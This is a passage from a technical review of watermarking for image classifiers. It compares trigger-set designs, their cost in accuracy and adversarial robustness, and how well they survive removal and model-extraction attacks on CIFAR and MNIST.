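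- Using fewer triggers raised robust accuracy but lowered watermark accuracy. With 25 triggers, the fall on MNIST was within the ten points that they considered acceptable, while the falls on the other two datasets were still too large. For CIFAR-10, they calculate that the chance of a false match rose from about $10^{-92}$ to $10^{-18}$. That is still far below any reasonable threshold, so an owner would give up little by using fewer triggers.
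- A smaller bound in adversarial training brought the Fashion MNIST fall within the limit but left the model unprotected against larger changes. The CIFAR-10 fall remained too large.

Szyller and Asokan's CIFAR-10 figures need some caution because their attack was probably much weaker than AutoAttack. Their small ResNet reached 82% robust accuracy with a bound of 10/255, while the best model in Bunzel's survey reached 75.28% with a smaller bound. The attack can still show that the watermarked model was easier to fool, but a stronger one might give a different gap.

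The robust accuracy of the watermarked Fashion MNIST models also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 11 points over ten runs. The average fall of 18 points is still well beyond what chance would explain. Thakkar and colleagues report no spread, so the size of the fall they measured is less certain, but robust accuracy fell in both studies.

### When the triggers have correct labels

Thakkar and colleagues also combined adversarial training with their other type of trigger, training images altered by more than the adversarial training bound. This watermark lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 points to 92.01% on MNIST, and by 5.1 points to 65.84% on Fashion MNIST. Watermarks that used unrelated images as triggers lowered it by 4.4 and 13.2 points, respectively.

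The altered triggers also survived copying better than the unrelated ones. When a thief knew nothing about the model's design, the surrogates matched 54% of the altered triggers on MNIST and 56% on Fashion MNIST, compared with 6% and 8% of the unrelated triggers. However, the surrogates were poor copies, with test accuracies of about 88% on MNIST and 74% on Fashion MNIST.

Thakkar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the triggers resembling the altered images the network already trains on. They do not say which labels the triggers had. If the triggers kept their true classes, learning them would amount to a little extra adversarial training with a larger bound, and we would expect little conflict. Because Szyller and Asokan's results varied so much between runs, someone should repeat Thakkar and colleagues' comparison before anyone relies on it.

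An older watermark, *BlackMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019), does use correct labels, and its designers report that it made their models more robust. The method hides a string of bits in a trained model's answers. It divides the classes into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. For each bit, it takes an image from the matching group and alters it heavily, so that the model mistakes it for a class in the other group. It then trains the model further to give the image its true class again, with an extra penalty if the answer falls in the wrong group.

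Other good classifiers would normally label the altered images correctly too, so Chen and colleagues make ten times as many as they need. They keep only those that the watermarked model classifies correctly and that the original model and three further-trained versions of it all misclassify.

The table shows the accuracy of their models on attacked images, in per cent. The four attacks are standard ones from the research literature.

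| Attack | MNIST, unwatermarked | MNIST, watermarked | CIFAR-10, unwatermarked | CIFAR-10, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 58.67 | 75.03 | 36.51 | 36.93 |
| JSMA | 4.98 | 10.20 | 76.56 | 77.21 |
| MIM | 59.24 | 77.47 | 53.97 | 56.82 |
| CW | 87.50 | 89.91 | 43.03 | 44.84 |

The gains were largest against MIM, the attack that Chen and colleagues used to make the triggers. They point out that learning the correct labels of altered images has much the same effect as adversarial training. Training on only 50 triggers had almost no effect on test accuracy, which was 99.42% on MNIST and 92.19% on CIFAR-10.

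The MNIST gains are substantial, but the CIFAR-10 gains are small and may not be meaningful. The attacks were probably weak, because the unwatermarked CIFAR-10 model still classified 37% to 77% of the attacked images correctly, whereas Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary network got none right under PGD at 8/255. The watermarked models also received 15 extra passes of training, and no control model received the same extra training without triggers.

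This filtering may not rule out every unrelated model. Chen and colleagues flag a model only if it reproduces every bit. None of the six unwatermarked models they tested per dataset did, but one ImageNet model with a different design matched 49 of 50 bits. A slightly better classifier might well have matched all 50.

Even so, the effects of correct and wrong labels differ fairly consistently. Zhu and colleagues' own watermark, which also uses correctly labelled triggers, lowered the success rate of the per-image attack on Imagenette from 32.36% to 21.20%. Wrong labels made models easier to fool in all three studies that tested them. No study has changed the labels while keeping the same trigger images and training method, but these results fit the idea that the watermark's harm comes largely from what the network learns about those images.

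### Does adversarial training protect the watermark?

Adversarial training makes a model's answers more stable, so one might expect it to make the watermark harder to remove. Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They stamped the word "TEST" on 1% of the training images and labelled those images "airplane". The table gives the watermark accuracy (%) after different removal attempts.

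| Attempt to remove the watermark | Ordinary training | PGD adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.56 | 98.66 | 98.97 |
| Further training | 56.78 | 20.59 | 46.24 |
| Deleting inactive neurons, then further training | 74.58 | 30.80 | 37.42 |
| Deleting neurons sensitive to weight changes | 25.34 | 46.47 | 23.77 |
| Further training guided by another copy of the model | 48.14 | 14.26 | 5.45 |
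| Combining the weights of two copies | 16.56 | 14.69 | 15.47 |
| Reconstructing the trigger and resetting related neurons | 21.02 | 45.56 | 54.67 |

Watermark accuracy averaged 40% across the six removal methods after ordinary training, 29% after PGD adversarial training and 31% after TRADES. PGD training helped against two of the six methods, and TRADES clearly helped against only one. Gan and colleagues explain that adversarial training keeps a model's answers stable when the image changes, while a thief who removes a watermark changes the weights. When they trained the watermark to withstand harmful changes to the weights, its accuracy after further training was 96.63%.

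This explains why adversarial training doesn't necessarily help, but not why it often made the watermark easier to remove. Perhaps the thief's further training uses unaltered images, so an adversarially trained model has to adapt to a different objective, which may move its weights further and erase more of the watermark. Gan and colleagues don't determine the cause. They also don't report the adversarially trained models' test accuracy after removal, which would show how much accuracy the thief lost by removing the watermark.

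Even the lowest figures may be enough to identify a stolen model. Gan and colleagues excluded images of aeroplanes, and an unwatermarked model should seldom mistake a stamped image of a cat or truck for an aeroplane, so a watermark accuracy of 20.59% would be suspicious. The experiment covers only thieves who have the model's weights, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training helps a watermark survive extraction.

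A thief can also use adversarial training. When Zhu and colleagues trained stolen models further in this way, only 25% of the margin-based watermark's triggers and 32% of MEA-Defender's still worked. The margin around each trigger evidently did little to protect the margin-based watermark from training that widened the margins around ordinary images.

### Must a watermark be a weakness?

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that, under their definitions, every classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every defender with limited computing power.

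In rough outline, an owner trains a model, gives it to someone else and looks for test questions that resemble ordinary inputs but that this person will answer badly. If the owner can't find any, the other person has a defence. If the owner finds some, and someone who trained a model independently could answer them correctly, the questions work as a watermark because they distinguish people who relied on the owner's model from those who did not. If nobody with the allowed computing power can answer them correctly, they are an attack that works on everyone.

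In this framework, a watermark is a weakness that the thief cannot repair. Suppose the owner's model errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. Even with full access to the model, the thief must then answer more than a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the watermark questions wrongly, while someone who trained a model independently can keep their error on those questions to $2\varepsilon$ or less.

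A watermark and a defence can still coexist. The theorem guarantees at least one of the three, and Głuch and colleagues construct tasks that allow both. In those tasks, the watermark is secure against thieves with little computing power, while a defender with more can resist every attack. Their defence may also reject a suspicious set of inputs instead of classifying it, which robust accuracy doesn't allow. The theorem concerns what is possible for a task, so an owner can't use it to predict how robust a particular watermarked network will be.

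No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the robust accuracy of watermarked models. Measurements on newer models would be more useful than the existing tests, which use small images or an easy ten-class dataset, networks no larger than a ResNet-18, and mostly weak attacks. None compares a margin-based model with an ordinarily trained, unwatermarked one under AutoAttack at the usual 8/255 bound, which would be the most direct test of whether the lost accuracy brings any robustness.

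Szyller and Asokan doubt that a larger network would remove the conflict, because their models already fitted the training data well. They did not test one, though, and a larger network may be better at storing the triggers separately from everything else, which a model can fail to do even when it fits them.

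## Can a watermark avoid the accuracy cost?

A watermark can largely avoid reducing accuracy, at least on the small image datasets that researchers use for these tests. Several newer watermarks survive copying and lower test accuracy by less than one percentage point, and one method doesn't change the model at all. In exchange, depending on the design, the owner may run a greater risk of accusing an innocent developer, spend more on training, or need to see the suspect model's probabilities.

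### Why the loss might be unavoidable

Kim and colleagues used ordinary photographs with random wrong labels as triggers, so the triggers contradict the rest of the training data. If every watermark had to do this, some loss of accuracy might be inevitable, although Kim and colleagues hope that a later method will improve both accuracy and the watermark. Wrong labels don't always lower accuracy much, though. Ordinary trigger sets usually lower it by less than a percentage point, and the wrongly labelled helper examples that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli used in adversarial training raised it.

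The bound that Hu and colleagues place on the information in a single answer is a more general argument. As before, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y_{\text{sem}}$ the true class, $Y_w$ the owner's label and $C$ the number of classes. The bound follows in a few steps from the definition of entropy, $H$, which is the average number of bits it takes to specify an uncertain quantity:

$$I(\hat{Y}; Y_w \mid Y_{\text{sem}}) \;\le\; H(\hat{Y} \mid Y_{\text{sem}}) \;=\; H(\hat{Y}) - I(\hat{Y}; Y_{\text{sem}}) \;\le\; \log C - I(\hat{Y}; Y_{\text{sem}})$$

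Once we know the true class, the model's answer can contain no more information about the owner's label than the entropy that remains in the answer. This remaining entropy is the answer's total entropy, which is at most $\log C$, minus the part that the true class accounts for. Hu and colleagues conclude that an owner who sees only the top class can't have both high accuracy and a watermark that is hard to remove.

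The bound allows a model to have both perfect test accuracy and a perfect watermark. Suppose a model classifies all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gives the owner's random wrong label on all 100 triggers. Over these 10,100 inputs, an answer carries about 3.21 bits about the true class, out of a possible 3.32, so the bound leaves 0.11 bits per answer for the watermark. Each trigger label takes about 3.17 bits, but only 1% of the inputs are triggers, so the labels need an average of just 0.03 bits per answer.

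Hu and colleagues' labelling experiment doesn't support the bound as an explanation either. A single shared label lowered accuracy by 11.31 points, while random labels lowered it by 2.28. If the bound explained the cost, the random labels should have lowered accuracy more, because they carry about three bits each and should conflict more with the task. A shared label never varies, so it carries no information and the bound puts no limit on it.

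A thief could also remove the random labels with little loss of accuracy. Further training erased most of them and left test accuracy at 90.85%, less than a percentage point below the source model's.

Triggers that look nothing like the training data avoid most of the accuracy loss. But Hu and colleagues prove that if triggers and ordinary inputs never overlap, some internal representation keeps everything useful for the task and nothing about the owner's labels. A thief who finds such a representation can remove the watermark without losing accuracy. This fits Poursiami and colleagues' extraction tests, in which no copy kept the watermark on any of the four datasets.

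The proof shows that such a representation exists, but a thief won't always find it. On CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues still detected 65% of the copies when the triggers were unrelated images.

### Six designs compared

The table shows CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for six designs that try to reduce the accuracy loss. The "unrelated model" column gives the share of triggers that an independently trained model matches, which determines how many matches count as evidence of theft. The last two columns give the share that a copy matches when trained on the source model's probabilities or on its top class only. For two designs, Hu and colleagues instead measured the share of copies detected.

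| Design | Accuracy without watermark | Accuracy with watermark | Unrelated model | Copy trained on probabilities | Copy trained on top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, no pull on features | none reported | 91.70 | about 25 (estimate) | 52 | 37 |
| Li and colleagues, with pull | none reported | 87.90 | about 25 (estimate) | 74 | 56 |
| Zhu and colleagues | none reported | 94.04 | −1 | 88 | – |
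| Hu and colleagues (TOPMark) | 94.6 | 94.6 | about 50 | all detected | all detected |
| *T2S* | 90.05 | 89.54 | 0.3 | 99.9 | 97.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 94.6 | 93.7 | – | all detected | – |
| *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* | 91.00 | 91.00 | 53 to 58 | 85 | 74 |

Zhu and colleagues' score can be negative because they subtract accuracy on a second set of images.

### Triggers that are already ambiguous

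Li and colleagues look for photographs that an ordinary model nearly gets wrong. They first train an unwatermarked model and calculate, for each training image $x$ with true class $y$,

$$\max_{j \ne y} M^j(x) - M^y(x)$$

where $M^j(x)$ is the model's score for class $j$. They take the 100 images with the highest values as triggers and label each one with the wrong class that scored highest.

Suppose a horse has the colouring of a dog. The network can classify it as a dog using the colour, which it already uses to recognise dogs. The thief's queries will probably include dogs of that colour, so the copy can learn the same connection and misclassify the horse too.

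The choice of photographs strongly affected how many triggers survived. In copies of the CIFAR-10 models, 74% of the ambiguous triggers survived, compared with 12% of randomly chosen ones, although the two source models were almost equally accurate. Mislabeling the photographs that the ordinary model classified most confidently lowered accuracy the most, and only 1% of those triggers survived. On CIFAR-100, the survival rates were 77%, 56% and 9%, respectively.

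Accuracy and watermark survival also depended on the labels. When Li and colleagues gave the ambiguous CIFAR-10 photographs random wrong labels, accuracy fell to 85.66% and survival to 32%. With the least plausible wrong labels, accuracy was 86.92% and survival was 2%.

The extra loss term that pulls each trigger's features towards its assigned class still involves a trade-off. When Li and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 0.1, accuracy fell and more triggers survived. The term lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost four points and raised survival from 52% to 74%. It made much less difference in other networks. It lowered a VGG11's accuracy by 0.5 points and raised survival from 65% to 68%, and the changes in a vision transformer were similar in size. In those networks, most of the benefit came from choosing the right photographs.

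However, ambiguous triggers are weaker evidence of theft. Li and colleagues use a t-test to compare a suspect model's answers with those of an unwatermarked model. A copy that matched 46 of 100 margin-based triggers gave a p-value of about $10^{-14}$, while a copy that matched 52 of the ambiguous triggers gave $10^{-4}$. The unwatermarked model must have matched many of the ambiguous triggers too, and working backwards from the p-values suggests about a quarter of them on CIFAR-10 and nearly half on ImageNet.

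This is to be expected, since an unrelated model might well misclassify these photographs in the same way. If it has a one-in-four chance of matching each trigger, the owner needs about 40 matches in 100, rather than 21, to keep the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand. On CIFAR-10, copies of the full version clear that threshold. A copy of the more accurate version, without the pull, fell short with 37 matches when the thief trained it on the top class only.

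The supply of ambiguous photographs is also limited. Doubling the trigger set from 100 to 200 hardly changed test accuracy, but the copy matched only 88 of the 200 triggers, compared with 75 of the original 100.

### Correct labels on difficult images

Zhu and colleagues avoid wrong labels. They generate trigger images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Each image clearly belongs to a class, but an ordinary classifier gets it wrong because they adjust the initial noise, the intermediate steps and the finished picture to increase the classifier's loss. The owner then trains the model being watermarked to give these images their correct labels.

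A copy doesn't automatically learn to recognise these difficult images, so Zhu and colleagues also make the source model easier to imitate. They train it to give similar predictions whether or not a random patch covers part of an image, and to keep its predictions after small, harmful changes to its weights. They also soften the probabilities it returns, which gives the copy more information about the less likely classes.

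On CIFAR-10, the resulting model was 8.3 points more accurate than the margin-based one, and its copies scored 88.0% on the triggers, compared with 78.6% for copies of the margin-based model. The differences were larger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 79.60% against 69.22% and the copies scored 83.0% against 52.4%. Unlike the margin-based model, the new one also classified all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly.

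The comparison is not quite fair, because Zhu and colleagues applied their extra training techniques to the whole training set. Some of these techniques can raise accuracy by themselves, and there is no unwatermarked CIFAR model trained the same way to compare against. On Imagenette, where they do report an unwatermarked model, accuracy was 98.32% without the watermark and 98.00% with it, a difference within the variation between runs. But if the unwatermarked model had ordinary training, the extra techniques may have offset part of the accuracy lost to the watermark.

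Giving triggers correct labels makes false accusations harder to rule out, because any sufficiently good classifier might also label them correctly. Zhu and colleagues therefore generate a second set of difficult images that the watermarked model still gets wrong. They subtract the suspect model's accuracy on this set from its accuracy on the triggers. A generally strong classifier should do about equally well on both, while a copy should do better on the triggers. Their unwatermarked models scored between −1% and 0.2%, so the correction worked, though it would be useful to repeat the test with much stronger models.

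A thief can weaken this watermark too. Adversarial training of a stolen CIFAR-10 model lowered the score to 56%, still more than twice that of the margin-based watermark. The owner also needs a diffusion model that can generate images of the classes in question, which may be difficult for specialised data such as medical scans. The softened probabilities may be less useful to customers who rely on them.

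### A watermark in the lower probabilities

Hu and colleagues respond to their own bound with TOPMark, a watermark that uses more of the model's output. It hides one bit in the probabilities of all classes except the top one.

For example, a trigger can be a rotated photograph of a ship, which the model can still classify as "ship". A secret key divides the other classes into two groups, and the owner calculates the average probability in each. If the first group has the higher average, the trigger encodes 0, and otherwise 1. During training, an extra loss adjusts the probabilities so that the trigger encodes the bit the owner chose. It is hard for a dishonest owner to fit a watermark to somebody else's model afterwards, because the key depends on the identities of the owner and the model, and the rule for reading the bit has no adjustable parameters.

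TOPMark lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on six datasets of images, shopping records and news text. Hu and colleagues detected at least 95% of the models after every removal attack in their main tests, including copying. They also found that letting the owner see only the top three probabilities worked nearly as well as showing the full list.

An unrelated model matches about half of the bits by chance, so each trigger is weaker evidence than a trigger with ten possible labels. With 100 triggers, the owner needs at least 66 matches to keep the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand. Adding triggers can make up for this, so the problem is minor.

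The main limitation is that the owner must see the suspect model's output probabilities. Hu and colleagues point out that many commercial services provide them, but a thief can return only the top class. Adding random noise to the outputs hides the watermark less effectively, because the noise made the model much less useful before it substantially reduced the number of matches.

The thief may also see only the source model's top predicted class. Hu and colleagues still detected every such copy on CIFAR-10, but only 55% of them on CIFAR-100. They argue that the thief gained little on CIFAR-100, because the copy's accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 75.6% for the source. But the thief in these experiments had only a fifth of the training data, which probably explains much of the drop. A thief with more images might get an accurate copy with an equally weak watermark.

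TOPMark may also make the probabilities below the model's top answer less accurate, which test accuracy can't measure. The thief never queries the secret triggers, so the copy has to learn the watermark from the source model's answers to other images. If the top answers to those images are almost unchanged, the lower probabilities presumably contain information about the owner's rule. This wouldn't matter to a customer who uses only the top answer, but it might matter to a doctor who looks at the second and third most likely diagnoses. To find out, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of the lower probabilities with and without the watermark.

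### Rehearsing the theft

*T2S* adds a simulated thief to the training. The owner starts with a source model that has learned an ordinary trigger set and a second model that has not, which stands in for the thief's copy. Let $\theta_T$ be the source model's weights and $\theta_S$ the copy's. In each round, the copy takes a step towards imitating the source model's answers to ordinary images, and the training program then adjusts the source model:

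$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_S} L_{\text{copy}}(\theta_T, \theta_S)$$

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \mu \left( \nabla_{\theta_T} L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta_S') + \alpha\, \nabla_{\theta_T} L_{\text{task}}(\theta_T) \right)$$

$L_{\text{copy}}$ measures how far the copy's answers are from the source model's. $L_{\text{trigger}}$ is the updated copy's loss on the triggers, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the source model's loss on ordinary images. The step sizes are $\eta$ and $\mu$, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of ordinary accuracy. The first gradient in the second line measures how changing the source model would have changed what the copy learned. Training therefore moves the source model towards answers on ordinary images that pass the watermark on to the copy.

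The triggers are 500 images of one class, each with a faint pattern added, which the owner labels as another class. When the triggers were CIFAR-10 trucks labelled "frog", the rehearsal raised the share that survived copying from 3.7% to 99.9%. The copies' test accuracy was about 87% with or without the rehearsal.

The source model's accuracy was 0.5 points below that of an unwatermarked model. The paper reports losses of 0.5 to 1.0 points for the other watermarks it tested on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, all five methods were within about half a point of the unwatermarked model. The methods differed much more in how well their triggers survived copying. For example, the entangled watermark lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.9 points, but only 15% of its triggers survived. This result is therefore not evidence that a strong entangled watermark would also cause only a small loss of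 accuracy.

The 0.5-point loss also depends on a favourable choice of classes. Over all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy averaged 88.34%, 1.7 points below the unwatermarked model. Survival averaged 99.3%, but fell to 78% when cats were labelled "dog". An owner can try several pairs and keep the best, but should check the accuracy on each class separately, because a 0.5-point loss is about 50 test images, and if all of them are trucks, accuracy on trucks falls by 5 points.

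Some of the trade-off remains. Lowering $\alpha$ helped more triggers survive but reduced accuracy somewhat. With triggers blended from two classes, the rehearsal raised survival from 31% to 99.7%, but the copies' accuracy fell from 86.69% to 83.31%, which suggests that the source model also lost accuracy. The networks also had only 40 passes of initial training, and the unwatermarked one reached 90.05% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for Hu and colleagues' ResNet-18. The accuracy loss may be different in a fully trained model.

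Survival was lower in some harder tests. On CIFAR-100, 69% of the triggers survived when the thief saw only the top class. In a smaller CIFAR-10 model trained on both the source model's outputs and the true labels, 74% survived on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

The rehearsal needs second derivatives, which take a lot of memory and time. One pass with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 425 seconds and 4.9 gigabytes of memory on a single graphics card. Larger batches cut the time to 137 seconds but needed 17.6 gigabytes. The owner needs only a few passes, so these requirements are manageable for small models, but they could be a serious obstacle for large ones. The rehearsal can't replace the initial training, because a network trained with it from the start reached only 36% accuracy.

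### A separate class for the watermark

Xiao and colleagues' class-feature watermark uses varied images from outside the task, all labeled as one class. It doesn't mislabel ordinary images or put a decision boundary between a photograph and an altered copy of it. They avoided such boundaries because their own removal attack exploits them.

Images from outside the task would normally have the same problem as unrelated triggers. In a linear model, a thief who queries inputs $x$ learns the values of $\theta x$. If a trigger $t$ is at right angles to every $x$, those values don't constrain $\theta t$, so the copy can give any answer for $t$. Xiao and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the new class and the ordinary images more similarly. They also keep the images of the new class close together in the hidden layers, so that the class doesn't break up during copying. In their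 tests, at least 70% of the watermark remained after extraction followed by their removal attack.

Hu and colleagues detected every extracted copy, but did worse when the thief had the weights. They detected 55% of the CIFAR-10 models and none of the Caltech-101 models after the thief deleted inactive neurons and trained the models further. An owner who worries mainly about extraction may accept this weakness, but it is serious if the weights could leak.

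Hu and colleagues also mention a 2026 branch-based design that changes the structure producing the model's answers so that the watermark does not compete with the original task. Such a design could leave ordinary answers unchanged. But if a separate branch handles only the triggers, a thief who queries the model with ordinary images would have no way to copy that branch, so the design's resistance to extraction needs testing.

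### Leaving the model unchanged

The method in *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* does not reduce the model's accuracy, because the owner never retrains the model. The owner instead searches for odd answers that the model already gives and that a copy is likely to share.

To find a trigger, the owner blends two photographs of different classes in random proportions. If the model assigns the blend to a third class, the blend becomes a candidate. The owner then makes 64 copies of the model, adds random numbers to each copy's weights, and keeps the candidate only if every copy assigns it to the same class as the original model does.

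If all 64 noisy copies agree, another copy made the same way will probably agree too. The paper derives a lower bound of 90% on that probability. The bound doesn't cover a thief's copy, because extraction produces weights further from the original than the noise does. Even so, copies of the CIFAR-10 model matched 85% of the triggers when the thief trained them on probabilities and 74% when the thief used only the top class. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 79% and 75%.

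Unrelated models also match many of the triggers. Models with other architectures, trained independently on CIFAR-10, matched between 53% and 58% of them, while models trained on photographs of house numbers matched about 13%. Some of the odd answers evidently come from the training data rather than from the particular model. Two companies that train on the same public dataset could therefore have similar watermarks even if neither copied the other.

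If an unrelated model matches 58% of the triggers on average, an owner with 100 triggers needs about 74 matches to keep the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand. Copies trained using only the top predicted class also match 74% on average, so about half of them would go undetected. Adding triggers doesn't affect accuracy here, and using 1,000 would lower the threshold to about 63%, as long as other unrelated models behave like the ones in the experiment. The paper also proposes keeping only triggers on which independent models disagree with the owner's model, which would address the problem more directly. Its main results don't appear to use this filter, so it is unclear how many triggers would pass it or how well they would carry over to copies.
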